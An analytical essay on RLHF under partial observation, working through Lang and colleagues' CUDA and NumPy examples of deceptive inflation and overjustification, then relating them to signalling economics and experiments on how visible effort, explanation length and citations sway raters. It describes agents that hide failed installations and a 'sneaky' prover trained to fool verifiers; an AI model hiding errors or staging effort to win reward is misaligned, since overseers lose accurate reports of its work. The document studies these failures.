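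Installing the driver is worth 1 point and installing CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses a further $r$, because the reviewer may object to it. When the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The reviewer's suspicion, $h$, is the probability they give to the hidden failure.

An honest stop is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth $-4-r$, so a log that mentions only the driver has a believed value of $1-h(5+r)$, where $h$ is the level of suspicion. When only one attempt in ten succeeds, with $r=1$ and $h=0.9$, the believed value is $-4.4$.

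| Policy | True performance $J$ | Apparent performance $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −4.4 |
| Attempt CUDA openly | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempt CUDA and hide any error | −3.4 | −2.86 |

The best policy is to leave CUDA alone, but training picks an open attempt to install it, which loses 3.5 points. The reviewer underestimates the best policy by 5.4 but judges the open attempt accurately. Lang and colleagues describe the agent as attempting the installation only to prove that it wasn't doing so secretly.

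This explanation accounts for part of the gain. The open attempt looks 1.9 points better than stopping, and 1.5 of those points come from the one attempt in ten that succeeds. The other 0.4 would remain even if the attempt were certain to fail, because an open failure is worth $-4$ and a log that mentions only the driver seems to be worth $-4.4$. The agent would therefore make the attempt even if the chance of success were practically zero.

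This reviewer votes for an open failure over an honest stop in about 60% of comparisons, while a reviewer who could see everything would do so in fewer than 1%.

An open failure looks better than silence when $h(5+r)>5$, or

$$h>\frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r=1$ the switching point is about 0.83, and below it the agent does better by hiding its errors. At a suspicion of 0.5, the hidden attempt has an apparent performance of $-0.7$, compared with $-2$ for stopping and $-2.5$ for the open attempt. Training therefore picks the hidden attempt, which is deceptive inflation, and its actual performance is only $-3.4$. Again, no level of suspicion gets the reviewer the best agent, because stopping never has the highest apparent performance. The log of a hidden attempt looks the same as the log of stopping if the attempt fails, and far better if it succeeds.

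When CUDA is more likely to install, the same suspicion of 0.9 leads to the best policy. If half of all attempts succeed, that policy is the open attempt, with a true performance of 3.5. A reviewer with a suspicion of 0.5 gets the hidden attempt instead, which has a true performance of 3 but appears to have 4.5. Attempting CUDA is worthwhile whenever it succeeds more than a third of the time, and strong suspicion then does no harm. When the chance of success is lower, strong suspicion can lead the agent to attempt installations it should skip. A reviewer who doesn't know how likely each installation is to succeed can't tell which case applies.

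Emmons called overjustification a "tax" on caution. In the CUDA example, it amounts to 3.5 points on jobs where the installation rarely succeeds and zero on jobs where it usually does. He also told Filan that some display might be part of teaching the agent, since an agent that works out of sight may have to spend effort showing what it did before anyone can give it correct feedback. These examples exclude that benefit because the reviewer's values and beliefs stay fixed, and the trained agent keeps giving up performance for the display in every later job.

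The CUDA example also depends on how little the agent can communicate. The agent could avoid the problem by writing "CUDA not attempted" in the log if the reviewer believed it, but it can only show that it isn't hiding a failure by trying the installation where the reviewer can see it. Agents that write reports have an option that sacrifices less task performance.

### The simulations

Lang and colleagues also ran the examples through a small version of RLHF. The reviewer was a formula that gave the probability of each vote from the beliefs and values above. The training data were 28 pairs of distinct trajectories, each with its exact voting probability, so the votes had no sampling noise. The reward model was a list with one number for each state. They trained it to predict the votes with 113,400 updates, then used value iteration, a standard planning method, to find the best policy for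 it.

For each setting, all ten training runs produced the same policy. The table gives the results for ordinary RLHF, which treats the votes as if the reviewer had seen everything. The penalty $r$ is 1 throughout, and each arrow runs from the best policy to the trained one.

| Example and setting | What the trained agent does | True performance | Overestimation | Underestimation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
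| CUDA, 50% success, suspicion 0.5 | Attempts it and hides errors | 3.5 → 3 | 0 → 1.5 | 0 → 0 | Deceptive inflation |
| CUDA, 10% success, suspicion 0.9 | Attempts it openly | 1 → −2.5 | 0 → 0 | 5.4 → 0 | Overjustification |
| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.9 | Stops | 3 → 1 | 0 → 4.5 | 0.25 → 0 | Both |
| NumPy, 50% success, trust 0.1 | Uses the verbose log | 3 → 2.5 | 0 → 0 | 2.25 → 0 | Overjustification |

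In a second set of runs, Lang and colleagues tested the switching points by holding the chance of success at 50% and varying the penalty and the reviewer's belief. In the CUDA example, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to installing openly exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the agent deviated from the formula four times, each time using the verbose log when it should have stopped according to the formula.

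The paper doesn't explain these misses, but I suspect the reward model caused them. The formula assumes that training can give every trajectory whatever score the votes imply. In the simulation, a trajectory's score had to be the sum of the numbers for its states, and one number for a failed NumPy installation can't fit both of the gaps in the reviewer's values. If the agent tries NumPy before Python, the attempt fails, and the reviewer values the result 1 point below doing nothing. If the attempt fails after Python, the reviewer values the result $1+5b$ points below stopping after Python, because the reviewer gives an agent that stops the benefit of the doubt.

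A compromise between them makes failure after Python look less bad, relative to stopping, than the reviewer thinks it is. That favours attempting the installation, and all four misses are in this direction. In the CUDA example the two gaps are the same size, so the list of numbers can reproduce the votes exactly, and the simulation agreed with the formula everywhere. Rerunning the NumPy example with a separate score for each trajectory would show whether the compromise causes the misses.

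The simulation is also relevant to Emmons's suggestion that an agent might work out which states reviewers value and then pursue them without displaying its effort. The reward model assigned values to states, yet the agent still used the verbose log. However, the reward model treated a silent success and a verbose success as unrelated states, so it couldn't apply what it learned about the value of NumPy from one to the other. A neural network might learn what the two have in common, but the simulation doesn't show whether it would.

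In the runs, fitting a reward model to these votes and optimising against it produced the failures the algebra predicts, even with noiseless data and a reviewer who follows the assumed voting rule exactly. In the CUDA example, the evidence is weaker for overjustification than for deceptive inflation. The runs that varied suspicion all used a 50% chance of success, where the open attempt is the right choice, so the needless attempt at CUDA appears only at the single setting in the table. The agreement across ten runs doesn't add much, since every run used the same tiny environment and the same votes.

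In a blog post about the paper, Lang and colleagues call the work "fully theoretical", which seems fair, since the simulations involved neither people nor a language model. The size of each loss depends on rewards that the researchers chose. Nobody measured how much users dislike long logs or how often they take silence for failure, and a different penalty or belief would change the agent's behavior. Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that in a complex environment, real reviewers would form beliefs only about some features of what happened.

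Unlike the simulated reviewer, real reviewers can also check an agent's claims. They can try to use NumPy and find out in a few seconds whether it is installed. The example applies to users who vote before they check, and to work that takes much longer to check.

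## Economic models of costly display, and when the cost is worth paying

Emmons's account of overjustification reminded Filan of costly signalling, the economists' term for spending resources to prove a quality that others can't see. Emmons said that he and his co-authors hadn't consciously drawn on the idea, but thought two fields had converged on the same problem. In the economic models, the people who judge quality usually reason well, yet display can still waste resources. The models also help to identify when display is worthwhile.

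### Who pays for the signal

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. Some will produce 1 unit and the others 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but $y$ units of it cost a less productive applicant $y$ and a more productive one $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ units of education and 1 to everyone else.

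Nobody gets more education than $y^*$, because more brings no extra pay. An unproductive applicant nets 1 without education and $2-y^*$ with it, so they go without if $y^*$ is above 1. A productive applicant nets 1 without education and $2-y^*/2$ with it, so they get it if $y^*$ is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, and the employer's experience confirms the belief behind the pay scale. A requirement of 1.9 sorts applicants no better than one of 1.1, but it costs each productive applicant another 0.4.

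Suppose the two groups are equal in size. If nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, unproductive applicants get 1 and productive ones keep $2-y^*/2$, which is also less than 1.5. Every applicant is worse off, although each has made the best choice available. Productive applicants can gain from signalling only if they are a minority. Spence accepts that sorting may still benefit society by putting the right people in the right jobs, so signalling should be compared with other ways of sorting applicants.

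When education serves as a signal to employers, the applicant pays for it. In overjustification, Emmons told Filan, the human bears the loss and the agent benefits, because the agent's reward is the human's estimate of its performance. Emmons added that the agent could also be said to lose if its purpose is to serve the human, but the training algorithm in the paper does no worse at its own objective.

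This difference affects how much display to expect. An applicant bears the whole cost of a degree and stops when it exceeds the gain in pay, while an agent loses reward only for costs that the reviewer notices. In the cleaning example, the parents mark the afternoon down from 10 to 8 for the detours. If they saw the broom but didn't notice the lost time, they would value the afternoon at 10 when it was worth 8. Compared with the shortest route, their underestimation would fall from 6 to 0 and their overestimation would rise from 0 to 2, so the child would meet both definitions.

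Spence also shows that a signal can be informative only if it costs less for those who have the quality it signals. The verbose NumPy log meets this condition because, in that example, only a real installation produces it. A report's claim that the tests passed doesn't, since an agent can write it just as easily without running any tests.

Such a display can still persist. Suppose education costs both groups the same, and the employer assumes that anyone with less than $y^*$ units is unproductive. If the groups are of equal size, everyone will meet any requirement below 0.5 to avoid the low wage, and the employer learns nothing from it. The employer keeps this belief because no applicant with less education ever appears to disprove it. Something similar could happen with an agent that always shows its work, because the reviewer no longer sees work presented without that display and can't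 learn whether it was good.

In Spence's model, the employer eventually learns how productive each hire is and revises the pay scale. A reviewer who votes on a log may never learn what it left out, so a mistaken belief can last longer in training than in the job market. An applicant can signal without intending to, just by responding to the wages on offer, and an agent can do the same by responding to reward.

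### Why sellers pay to break a silence

Another group of models concerns sellers who know the quality of their product and can prove it but can't lie about it. If proof is free, the seller of the best product provides it. Buyers then assume that any seller who doesn't has a lesser product, so the seller of the second-best product gains by providing proof too, and the same reasoning applies to each seller down to the worst. *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient* (Celik, 2014) credits this "unraveling" result to papers by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom.

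The result changes if proof costs something. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, buyers pay whatever quality they expect, and proof costs 0.2. If everyone below some quality $\theta^*$ stays silent, a silent seller gets the average of that group, $\theta^*/2$. The seller at the threshold is indifferent when

$$\theta^*-0.2=\frac{\theta^*}{2}$$

which gives $\theta^*=0.4$. Sellers above 0.4 pay for proof, and the rest stay silent and get 0.2. The accounting researcher Verrecchia found a similar rule for company managers, which Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, sets out in lecture slides. A manager releases information that is good enough to justify the cost of disclosing it and withholds the rest.

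Buyers in this market interpret silence correctly, but they would have bought the same products without proof, so proof only moves money between sellers. Sixty per cent of sellers spend 0.2 each on it, and the average seller ends up with 0.38 instead of 0.5. In *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, Jovanovic (1982) concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, and that a government would do best to subsidise sales without disclosure. He warned that the result seemed to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. This assumption does not hold for an agent that writes its own reports, because it can misrepresent the quality of its work.

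Before sellers learn the quality of their product, they would promise never to pay for proof if buyers would believe them, because the promise would save them 0.12 on average. Once a seller knows that the product is good, though, they want to prove it, and buyers expect this. The buyers' belief is right on average, but it doesn't change when one good seller decides not to pay for proof. A reviewer who knows the agent's policy would take such a decision into account.

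The subsidy doesn't carry over well to agents, because a silent seller still delivers a product, whereas an agent that shows no work may not have done any. A bonus for short logs would reward an agent that did nothing as much as one that did the task without showing its work.

Jovanovic's result also becomes less clear when information changes what people do. In Celik's model, the buyer chooses how much to buy, and buys more after seeing proof of high quality. If every quality is equally likely and worth buying, the seller still discloses at least as much as is best for welfare. Suppose the buyer's first unit is worth 2 at the highest quality and 1 at the lowest, the value of further units falls at a constant rate of 1, and disclosure costs 0.05. By Celik's formulas, the seller hides the lowest 18% of qualities, but hiding the lowest 73% would maximize welfare.

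Celik found two exceptions, both when demand is sensitive enough to price. The seller may disclose too little if some qualities aren't worth buying at all, or if the buyer expects mostly low quality. In both cases, a buyer who isn't told the quality can pass up a product worth having. Similarly, an agent that shows its work prevents a loss when the user would otherwise discard or redo sound work for lack of evidence that it was sound.

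### Seeing the work and seeing the result

In the disclosure models, a person who sees more at no cost is never worse off. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) found that seeing more can leave them worse off, depending on what they see. It studied experts who want to look able and an employer who may see an expert's action, its consequence, or both.

In his example, two situations, 0 and 1, are equally likely, and the expert succeeds by choosing the action that matches. Half of experts are good and half are bad, and they don't know which they are. Each receives a private hint about the situation. A bad expert's hint is right half the time in either situation. A good expert's hint is always right in situation 1 but only half the time in situation 0. An expert who follows the hint is therefore right three quarters of the time in situation 1 and half the time in situation 0, or 5/8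 of the time overall.

If the employer sees only success or failure, she puts the chance that the expert is good at 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure (the paper prints 2/5 for the latter, but its own probabilities give 1/3). The expert therefore wants to succeed, and follows the hint. If the employer also sees the action, she can work out the situation. An employer who expects experts to follow their hints would then hold these beliefs:

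| Expert's action | Chance of being good, situation 1 | Chance of being good, situation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Action 1 never looks worse than action 0 and sometimes looks better, so an expert whose hint points to 0 chooses 1 anyway. The best the employer can get is an expert who ignores the hint and is right half the time. She also learns nothing about the expert's ability.

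Seeing the action hurts her only when one hint is much better news about ability than the other. If good experts also recognised situation 0 at least three quarters of the time, they could follow their hints while she watched, and watching would help her. Prat also found that seeing actions is less likely to hurt her when she is more likely to see consequences, because only the fear of visible failure stops experts from conforming. His result assumes that she can't tie pay to what she sees by contract. Bengt Holmström had shown in 1979 that more information never hurts an employer who can write such a contract with a worker whose effort is hidden.

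As possible evidence, Prat cites a study by Josef Lakonishok and co-authors suggesting that US pension funds earned lower returns on shares than mutual funds did, although professionals watch pension funds more closely. This fits his prediction, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

A coding agent's log shows its actions, and running the finished program shows their consequences. Prat's result therefore gives some support to Cursor's view that judging complete outcomes produces better feedback, as long as users can judge the outcome. If a fault won't appear for months, users who can't see the log have little evidence for judging the work.

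Conformism is a different failure from overjustification, though. It leaves Prat's employer knowing less about the expert, while the parents who see the broom know more about the cleaning. Conformism also requires a reviewer who rewards the agent for seeming able. The reviewer in Lang and colleagues' model scores the work itself, so the agent has no error to exploit once she sees the full result. Real reviewers may well shift from scoring the work to rewarding apparent ability, and give marks for a procedure that looks expert. An agent with good reason to depart from the usual procedure would then lose marks for doing so.

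### When the information is worth the price

Filan raised the main objection to treating overjustification as a failure. It is bad by definition, since the agent does worse than it could, but someone who worries about AI systems misbehaving, or who has to design the next one, might be glad of an agent that works to show what it is doing, because they may catch a fault before it causes damage. The lost performance is the tax on caution that Emmons described, and caution may be the right policy. Emmons took back the word "paranoid" because he saw nothing irrational in wanting proof from an agent one can't simply trust.

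The objection is right about any display that the reviewer finds useful, and the formal definition allows for it. True performance $J$ measures the work by the reviewer's own standards, so if the parents value knowing that the house is getting cleaned, that value belongs in $J$ too. The detours subtract 2 points. If knowing is worth 3, an afternoon with detours is worth 11 and one without is worth 10, so carrying the broom past the television improves performance. The detours count as overjustification only if knowing is worth less than 2.

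The value of information depends on what people can do with it. Suppose one coding job in ten contains a fault that a long log would reveal, and reading the log loses 1 point. If a fault that surfaces later loses 20 points more than one caught now, the log is worth an average of 2 points per job, which is more than the point lost by reading it. If the difference is only 5 points, the log is worth half a point, and an agent that keeps writing it is overjustifying.

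Training has no reason to stop where the information stops being worth its price. Let $c$ be what a display costs the reviewer, $v$ what the information is worth to them, and $u$ how far they would underestimate the same work done quietly. If the display removes all doubt, then

$$\text{it raises true performance when } c<v,$$
$$\text{and apparent performance when } c<v+u.$$

Any display that lowers task performance by between $v$ and $v+u$ gains reward for the agent but leaves the reviewer worse off. The parents underestimate the shortest route by 6 points ($u=6$). If knowing is worth 1 point to them ($v=1$), training favours detours that lose up to 7 points, although only those that lose less than 1 are worthwhile. Putting a higher value on information raises both limits equally, so the range of harmful detours doesn't narrow.

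Display may also benefit people other than the reviewer. A developer planning the next version might learn a lot from a log that the person rating the agent finds tedious, but $J$, as Lang and colleagues define it, does not include that benefit. Filan also distinguished the tax, which describes the result of training, from display that helps teach the agent, which may be worthwhile only during training.

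A language model may give up some correct answers to make its answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models to write solutions that are easier to check, a quality they call legibility. Over several rounds, they trained small models, called verifiers, to predict whether a solution was correct, then trained a larger model, the prover, to write solutions in one of two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it accepted.

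The helpful prover became more accurate over training, and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure got better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The second result is a reason to be cautious about treating legibility as evidence of correctness, because a model rewarded for fooling a small verifier also became better at fooling people.

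The helpful prover became more accurate, but a model trained only to be correct might have gained more. The difference between the two is the accuracy given up for legibility, and whether legibility is worth that loss depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but its users can't spot its errors, while a more legible one is right 80% of the time and its users catch three quarters of its errors. A correct answer is worth 1 point, and an answer the user rejects is worth nothing. If acting on a wrong answer loses 5 points, the legible model averages 0.55 points per question and the other 0.4. If it loses only 1 point, the legible model averages 0.75 and the other 0.8.

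### How suspicious to be

The size of $u$ depends on the reviewer's trust, but telling reviewers to trust more risks the opposite failure, which occurred in the NumPy example once the reviewer's trust in silence passed 0.3.

The definitions put a limit on how much either kind of reviewer can lose. Training picks a policy $\hat\pi$ that looks at least as good as the best policy $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ can be better only to the extent that the reviewer undervalues $\pi^*$ or overvalues $\hat\pi$:

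$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\bar E^-(\pi^*)+\bar E^+(\hat\pi)$$

Suspicion tends to increase the first term, and trust tends to increase the second. For the suspicious NumPy reviewer, the limit was $2.25 + 0 = 2.25$ and the actual loss was 0.5. For the reviewer with a trust of 0.9, the limit was $0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75$ and the actual loss was 2.

When installation rarely succeeded in the CUDA example, the suspicious reviewer also got the better agent, since the open attempt was worth −2.5 and the hidden one −3.4. But suspicion can lead to a worse choice. Parents who gave no credit for unseen cleaning would prefer a child who wasted 9 of the afternoon's 10 points on showing them the broom to one who cleaned quietly.

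Reviewers who tried what Emmons called "strategically choosing B" would have to balance these losses. He said that a robot whose owner is too suspicious has to keep showing that it isn't destroying the house, while one whose owner isn't suspicious enough may learn that the owner wants the house destroyed. Filan noted that people rate a robot before its training is finished, so it might be rational for their beliefs not to match the robot that results. Someone who minds overjustification less than deception might choose to be slightly too suspicious. Emmons and his co-authors hadn't analysed how training would reach a good equilibrium.

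One reason to lean towards suspicion is that reviewers can usually see the burden this puts on them. A user can ask for a shorter log if theirs is tedious, but won't know to complain if the agent hid a failed installation. This holds only for drawbacks that are visible in the display itself. If an agent spends an hour demonstrating that the easy cases work instead of testing the awkward ones, the user may never learn what was left untested.

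## Experiments on whether people take visible effort for quality

The child with the broom gains only if his parents think better of the cleaning when they see signs of it. Lang and colleagues assume this response in their theorem and simulations. Psychologists and management researchers have tested it by changing how much effort a piece of work seems to have taken without changing the work itself. Ratings often go up, though not always. It is harder to find out whether the higher rating is more accurate, because the sign of effort may have corrected an underestimate, as the broom does, or made people overrate the work.

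### Hours spent on a poem

In 2004 Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz, Leaf Van Boven and William Altermatt proposed that people use effort as a rule of thumb for quality, which they called the effort heuristic. In their first experiment everyone rated the same poem, but some participants believed the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. The 18-hour group rated it more highly and thought a poetry magazine would pay more for it. In another experiment, half of the participants heard that one painting by Deborah Kleven had taken 4 hours and a second had taken 26, and the rest heard the reverse. People tended to prefer whichever painting they thought had taken longer, and self-described experts relied on the hours as much as novices did.

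Kruger and his co-authors also showed people pictures of medieval arms and armour, and told them that the blacksmith had spent either 15 or 110 hours on the final piece. Some saw a sharp image and others a blurred one, and the hours made more difference to those who saw the blurred one. This result is the part of their work most relevant to partial observability, because people relied more on effort when they could see less of the armour.

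Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the poem and painting experiments, but not the armour one. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, the painting result replicated among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but the poem result didn't. A revised version of the poem experiment on Prolific, another recruitment site, gave mixed results.

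The record may be mixed partly because people hold more than one theory about effort. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent, and found that what people inferred from the hours spent on a work depended on the theory they had in mind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, used 20 drawings from a test of everyday creativity and reported an "effort-derogation effect", in which effort counts against the work. A reviewer who thinks a good programmer would have finished in ten minutes may likewise be put off by a long log.

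The rule of thumb can still be reasonable, because careful work usually takes longer. Someone who knows little about poetry might judge poems more accurately by taking the hours into account. Kruger's experiments can't show whether the 18-hour group was too generous or the 4-hour group too harsh, because nobody knows how good the poem was.

*Work More, Then Feel More* included an independent check on quality, although it concerned people's opinions of their own work. Thirty-five people wrote advertising slogans with either high or low effort. The high-effort group rated their own slogans 4.84 on average, and the low-effort group rated theirs 3.95. Twenty-four judges who had not written any of the slogans rated them on a seven-point scale. Their ratings for the two groups, 2.54 and 2.48, did not reliably differ. Effort had raised the writers' opinion of their slogans without improving the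 slogans. If the judges were right, and writers and judges used the scale in the same way, both groups of writers overrated their work, and the high-effort group overrated it more.

### Watching a website search

Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, tested whether customers prefer a service that lets them see it working. They built an imitation of a popular travel website, and 266 people used it to look for the same trip. Everyone got the same list of flights, some at once and the rest after 10 to 60 seconds. Half of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while the other half also saw which sites the service was searching and which fares it had found. Participants then rated the service on four seven-point questions, including its quality and whether they would use it, and the researchers averaged the answers.

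People who saw the search gave an average rating of 5.36, and those who saw only the bar gave 4.96, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Ratings tended to fall as the wait got longer, but showing the search raised them at every wait length.

Both groups in that comparison waited equally long, so the display added no delay. Buell and Norton then had 118 people try two competing sites and choose between them. One site answered instantly, and the other made them wait.

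| Wait | Chose the slow site when it showed its search | Chose the slow site when it showed only a bar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

Most people who saw the search chose to wait a minute for flights that the other site had given them immediately. The slow site serves its customers worse and gains their approval by showing them work, which closely resembles overjustification. It meets the definition only if customers also undervalued the service without the display. Suppose a single customer gave the two average ratings from the first experiment, 4.96 without the display and 5.36 with it. The display's effect on that customer's errors depends on what the service was really worth.

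| True value of the service | Underestimation | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.54 → 0.14 | 0 → 0 |
| 5.1 | 0.14 → 0 | 0 → 0.26 |
| 4.8 | 0 → 0 | 0.16 → 0.56 |

The ratings fit all three rows equally well. Someone who sees flight results instantly may suspect that the site missed cheaper ones, and will undervalue the site if it did search thoroughly. In the experiment, though, the search was an animation, so people saw evidence of work that never took place.

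In another experiment, Buell and Norton told 116 participants that the service was searching either 3 sites or 36, made everyone wait 30 seconds, and later asked how many sites it had searched. The average guess was about 7 in the 3-site group and about 13 in the 36-site group. People who had watched the search guessed higher than people who had seen only the bar (11.9 against 8.7), and the display raised guesses by a similar amount in both groups. It therefore made guesses more accurate in the 36-site group but less accurate in the 3-site group.

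Those guesses did not affect how people rated the service. The group that saw the search rated it 4.89, compared with 4.46 for the others, and the actual number of sites made no reliable difference. A further experiment with 143 people also suggested this. Some participants read a list of about 100 sites the service was about to search, then waited 30 seconds with only a progress bar. They guessed that it had searched 53 sites, nearly twice as many as the people who watched the search (28), but rated it lower, at 4.49 compared with 5.13. People who had neither the list nor the display rated it 3.82, though the reported statistics imply that this group had only 18 members.

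Buell and Norton attribute the pattern to gratitude. In their account, people who see the search feel that the site is trying hard for them, so they feel grateful and value it more. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this explanation, but the answers all came from one survey at the end, and someone who simply liked the site might give high marks for effort, gratitude and value alike.

If they are right, it matters for how the theory applies to real reviewers. In Lang and colleagues' model a display works only by changing what the reviewer thinks happened. A grateful reviewer might reward the display even while knowing exactly what happened, and better information about the work wouldn't remove the agent's incentive. (If people enjoy being looked after, though, that enjoyment counts towards true performance.)

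Displaying effort can also backfire. On a simulated dating site, 280 people entered their preferences and received a "perfect match" with a compatibility score of 96.4%. Buell and Norton varied only the photograph, the wait and the display of effort. The table gives the average ratings for the most and least attractive photographs.

| What people saw while waiting | Attractive match | Unattractive match |
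|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the result was instant | 3.34 | 3.24 |
| A progress bar for 15 seconds | 3.05 | 3.23 |
| The search for 15 seconds | 4.06 | 2.47 |
| A progress bar for 30 seconds | 3.11 | 2.58 |
| The search for 30 seconds | 3.42 | 2.10 |

With an attractive match, ratings were higher after 15 seconds of visible searching than after an instant result, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). With an unattractive match, the visible search clearly lowered ratings, presumably because people concluded that the service had tried its best and could find nothing better. An agent whose failure is obvious may therefore gain nothing by showing how hard it worked. Showing effort helps when the result is decent, and perhaps also when the reviewer can't tell whether it is, although Buell and Norton didn't test that.

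Letting customers watch real work may change the work itself. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* describes two field and two laboratory experiments in food service, in which customers could see the staff at work and the staff could see the customers. Letting each group see the other raised customers' ratings of quality by 22.2% and cut service time by 19.2%. The faster service is the reverse of overjustification, since performance improved when the work became more visible. Experiments on whether people take visible effort for quality therefore have to hold the work fixed, because otherwise some of the rise in ratings may come from better food.

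### Longer explanations of the same answer

Researchers can compare people's confidence in an answer to a factual question with whether the answer is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with answers from three language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Some questions were multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, which most participants couldn't have answered unaided, and the others were short trivia questions.

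In the experiment on length, 179 people each estimated how likely each of 40 answers was to be right. Each answer appeared as a long explanation, a short one, or a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." For GPT-3.5, one of the three models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the single sentences had about 9. The researchers also varied how sure the model sounded, and balanced the versions so that each question appeared about equally often in every form.

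Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and more confident in short explanations than in bare statements. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against bare statements.

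The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, people were more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, compared with 50% for blind guessing. The statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two formats. Steyvers and colleagues think people were reading shallowly and using length as a cue. They compare this with a finding by Alexander Goldberg and co-authors that people rated longer peer reviews of scientific papers as more persuasive and informative even when the information was the same.

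On average, people already overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the default explanations, so it's tempting to conclude that length only inflates. But the two errors apply to each answer separately. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, anyone who is less than certain of a correct answer is underestimating it. Extra confidence reduces that error on correct answers and increases the opposite error on wrong ones. Suppose the model is right a fraction $a$ of the time and a longer explanation raises confidence by $\delta$ on every answer. Then

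$$\bar E^-\text{ falls by }a\delta,\qquad \bar E^+\text{ rises by }(1-a)\delta.$$

GPT-3.5 answered 55% of its questions correctly, though the researchers had picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. If a longer explanation added 10 percentage points of confidence whether or not the answer was right, underestimation would fall by 5.5 points and overestimation would rise by 4.5. If the user also minds the extra half-minute of reading, performance falls too, and the long explanation meets both definitions. For a model that is right 95% of the time, underestimation would fall by 9.5 points and overestimation would rise by 0.5, so almost all of the effect would be the kind that overjustification requires. Even if people respond to length in the same way in both cases, the balance between the two errors depends on how often the model is right.

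In the same experiment, people did respond sensibly to the models' wording. They were much less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To judge an answer, they needed a sign that varied with its quality, and length didn't.

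*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without seeing its explanations and then with them. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while the share of correct predictions rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, confidence went from about 55%, slightly below accuracy, to about 85%, well above it. That conversion is rough, since a person who gives a 4 doesn't necessarily mean 75%, and some of the rise may have come from practice. Still, the result illustrates how seeing explanations can turn slight underconfidence into overconfidence.

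More text from a model doesn't always make people more confident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness (2023)*, people judged whether claims were true with the help of retrieved passages, a model's explanation, or both. Those who read only the explanation were less confident than those who read the passages, whether their judgement was right or wrong. Still, people who judged wrongly had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Readers may trust what looks like outside evidence more than a model's account of itself, so citations should be examined too.

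### Citations that don't support the claim

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes from people using AI systems that search the web. Users typed a question, read answers from two unnamed systems, and could vote for the better one. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, they cast 12,652 votes on 13 systems. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, adding terms for features such as answer length and the number of sources cited.

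Longer answers won more votes (coefficient 0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209). On the researchers' normalised scale, an answer one unit longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 58% of votes, and one with a one-unit lead in citations wins about 55%. For simple factual questions the coefficient for length was about half as large, so users seem to value length less when they only want a fact.

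The researchers then used a language model to check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim attached to it. Users apparently rewarded irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) almost as much as those that supported the claim (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These votes come from real use, but Miroyan and colleagues didn't vary the citations while keeping the answer fixed, and they call their analysis "purely correlational". A fuller answer has room for more citations of every kind, so people may have voted for the content rather than the citations. The checking program also counted a citation as irrelevant when the claim went a little beyond the cited page's content, and readers might reasonably find such a page useful.

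Even if irrelevant citations do win votes, they may not make people overestimate the answer. The program checked whether the cited page supported the claim, but a claim can be true even if its citation is irrelevant. When an irrelevant link reassures a reader who doubted a true claim, the reader ends up closer to the truth for a bad reason. Under the formal definition, the link reduces underestimation just as a good citation would. If the claim is false, the same link causes an overestimate. Telling these cases apart would require checking whether the claims are true.

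The votes also don't show whether the citations made the answers worse. Readers who open an irrelevant citation may lose several minutes, but the readers it can most easily impress are those who don't open it and so lose no time.

### From people's ratings to an agent's habits

Of these results, the choice between the two travel sites shows most directly what training would reward. Suppose a developer trained a reward model on those choices, with $\beta=1$. A minute's wait with a visible search won 63% of comparisons against an instant answer, so the reward model would score it about 0.5 points higher than the instant answer. The same wait with a plain progress bar won 23%, so it would score about 1.2 points lower. An agent that maximised this reward would make people wait and show them a search.

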